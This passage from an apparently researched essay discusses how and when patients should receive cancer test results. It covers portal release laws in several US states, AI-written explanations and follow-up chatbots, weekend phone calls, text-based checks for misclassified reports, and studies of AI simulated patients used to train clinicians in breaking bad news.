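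Holding a result over the weekend doesn't get the patient to a surgeon any sooner. The patient spends the weekend wondering instead of knowing, and nobody has run a trial to find out which is worse for people who turn out to have cancer. Kellermann and colleagues cite research in which people waiting for possible bad news had cortisol levels as high as those of cancer patients. But patients who get the result right away can feel alone with it. In *When test results outpace care* (2026), Novant Health uses the story of Minnie Hughes of Charlotte, North Carolina, to argue for changing the release rules. Hughes found out from her portal that she had stage 3 breast cancer and couldn't make sense of the technical terms.

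Patients can often understand the basic result without help. In *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, 92% of people who got their result immediately through a portal reported it correctly, as did 90% of those who heard it from a genetic counsellor. But seven of 17 people with a variant of uncertain significance, a genetic change not yet known to be harmful or harmless, thought their test was negative. An AI explanation could be most useful for these uncertain results, but it could also make the misunderstanding worse if it sounded too comforting.

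Using AI to explain test results to patients probably wouldn't save clinicians much work. The closest evidence comes from *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*, in which a health system added plain-language educational material, without AI, to its test results. Among 205,139 patients, messages after results from primary care tests fell by only 0.8%. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions might do better than fixed text, but it would also have to refuse some of them. It could safely explain what "invasive" means and what usually happens next, but it shouldn't estimate how long a patient will live from a report that doesn't give the cancer's stage.

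The state laws produce odd results when a report is finished on a Friday. In Kentucky and Virginia, the portal can show it from 6 p.m. on Monday, so the surgeon has a working day to call the patient. Reed Smith describes the Texas delay as identical to Kentucky's, but the Texas law sets the delay in days instead of hours. Read literally, it allows release just after midnight on Monday morning, nine hours before the surgeon arrives at work. In California, the report stays offline until the surgeon has discussed it with the patient, even if that is on Wednesday.

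I think a better plan is for an on-call clinician to phone the patient at 9 a.m. on Saturday. That cuts the wait for the news to 15 hours and the wait to talk to a human by two days. None of the four state laws prevents this, because they restrict electronic release, not phone calls. A hospital with three such results on a typical Friday evening would need an hour and a half of a clinician's time if each call takes 30 minutes. History-taking chatbots might save that much clinician time during the week, but the hospital would have to move it to Saturday.

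The on-call clinician may know little about her treatment options, so the surgeon still has to call on Monday. Between the two calls, a chatbot could explain terms again and help her write down questions, which the MedStar participants were fairly willing to let it do. If she had asked to see her result immediately, and state law allowed it, she could open it on Friday evening under a banner giving the time of Saturday's call. A patient in the Canadian study suggested a similar banner.

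### When the software calls a cancer routine

Suppose another patient had a mole removed because she disliked the look of it. The order is marked "cosmetic", so the software classifies the result as routine. At 6 p.m. on Friday the pathologist reports melanoma. The hospital releases the report at once with a cheerful AI explanation and doesn't alert the on-call clinician. Her doctor, who expects nothing serious, may not open the report for days. Even the laws in Kentucky, Texas and Virginia might not help, since a cosmetic removal arguably wasn't "reasonably likely" to show cancer.

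A second check of the finished report's text would catch most cases like this. It would also raise false alarms, because "no evidence of melanoma" contains the word "melanoma". In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 reports, 100 are grave. Sorting by test catches 95% of the grave reports, and checking the text catches 80%. Each method wrongly flags 10% of the harmless reports.

| Method | Grave reports missed | Harmless reports flagged |
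|---|---|---|
| Sorting by test | 5 | 90 |
| Sorting by test, plus a check of the text | 1 | 171 |

The second check prevents four missed cancers but adds 81 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a nurse can clear each alarm in a minute, but not if each one makes a healthy patient wait a weekend. The calculation also assumes that the two checks fail independently, which is optimistic because a strangely worded report could cause both to fail.

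A result that really is normal can also mislead. AMGA's members describe patients who saw one normal result on their phones and left the emergency department before doctors had finished the evaluation. An explanation of a routine result should therefore mention any tests still to come.

### Helping the doctor deliver the news

AI could also help the doctor instead of talking to the patient. Färber, Schwabe and colleagues (2024), in *Physicians’ and Patients’ Expectations From Digital Agents for Consultations*, described three possible roles to 25 patients and 22 physicians. They held the interviews in early 2019, well before ChatGPT, so participants were reacting to an idea.

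| Role | What it does | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent expert | Advises the physician on a screen the patient can't see | All in favour | Most in favour |
| Communicative expert | Joins the conversation as a third party | Most in favour | About two-thirds against |
| Digital companion | Supports the patient between visits | Most in favour | Many saw potential |

Physicians thought that an AI speaking up during a consultation would threaten their authority and their patients' trust. Some patients wanted it there as an ally, while others suspected that the physician could tell it what to say. Ten of the 25 patients mentioned that they couldn't remember everything from a consultation, but none of the 22 physicians mentioned this problem. Physicians may therefore undervalue an AI companion that repeats what they told the patient.

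For bad news, researchers have mostly tried AI in a fourth role, playing the patient so that clinicians can practise. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, tested SOPHIE, an avatar of a woman who has advanced lung cancer and doesn't know it is incurable. The clinician talks to her aloud, then gets automated feedback on empathy, clarity and whether the clinician gave her a say.

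In 2024, 51 students and health professionals each talked with an actor playing a patient. The researchers then randomly assigned 26 to practise with SOPHIE and 25 to read about the same skills. Afterwards, everyone talked with an actor again. The actor and four reviewers scored each conversation, and the reviewers didn't know who had used SOPHIE.

| Average overall score (0 to 1) | Practised with SOPHIE | Read about the skills |
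|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| After | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gain | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The SOPHIE group improved much more than the reading group (d = 0.92), with less than half an hour of practice. But the SOPHIE group had started lower, so the two groups finished almost level, and people with unusually low first scores tend to improve anyway. The researchers checked for this in one skill, giving the patient a say, and found that among participants with similar starting scores, SOPHIE users still gained twice as much (0.16 against 0.08). The comparison with reading also can't show whether the AI itself helped or any practice with feedback would have.

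*Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot* (Müller, Lemberg and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, 162 medical students each had one typed conversation with a chatbot playing a patient. The 52 most advanced students had to tell a 58-year-old smoker that he had lung cancer. Afterwards they rated themselves 0.85 points better prepared to break bad news, on a scale from 0 to 10. But nobody else judged whether they had improved, and there was no control group. Students who have just spent 20 minutes on a task will usually feel readier for it.

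Typing also leaves out the patient's face, which doctors have to read in the Emotion step of SPIKES. In *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News*, Hauck, Schell and colleagues (2026) built a virtual reality patient whose facial expressions could be subtle or strong. Seven experienced clinicians had a lung cancer conversation with each version. They rated the two as equally realistic (5.26 out of 7), and only one noticed that the faces differed. They picked up emotion from the patient's words and voice, and four said that gestures and posture would add more than the face.

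The clinicians pressed a button to play a recorded doctor's lines, so they didn't practise anything themselves. The two scripts also differed in wording, which could have hidden a small effect of the face. Still, a doctor trained on such a patient might learn to listen carefully to patients but not to look at them.

None of these three studies measured benefit to real patients. Haut and colleagues came closest, but their patients were actors, and they didn't test whether the skills lasted. A hospital can try practice software at fairly low risk, because the patient still hears the news from a doctor. The main danger is that it makes poor communicators overconfident. The Berlin chatbot gave students an average grade of 83%, and the grades varied so little that a tactless student could easily have got nearly the same mark as a kind one.
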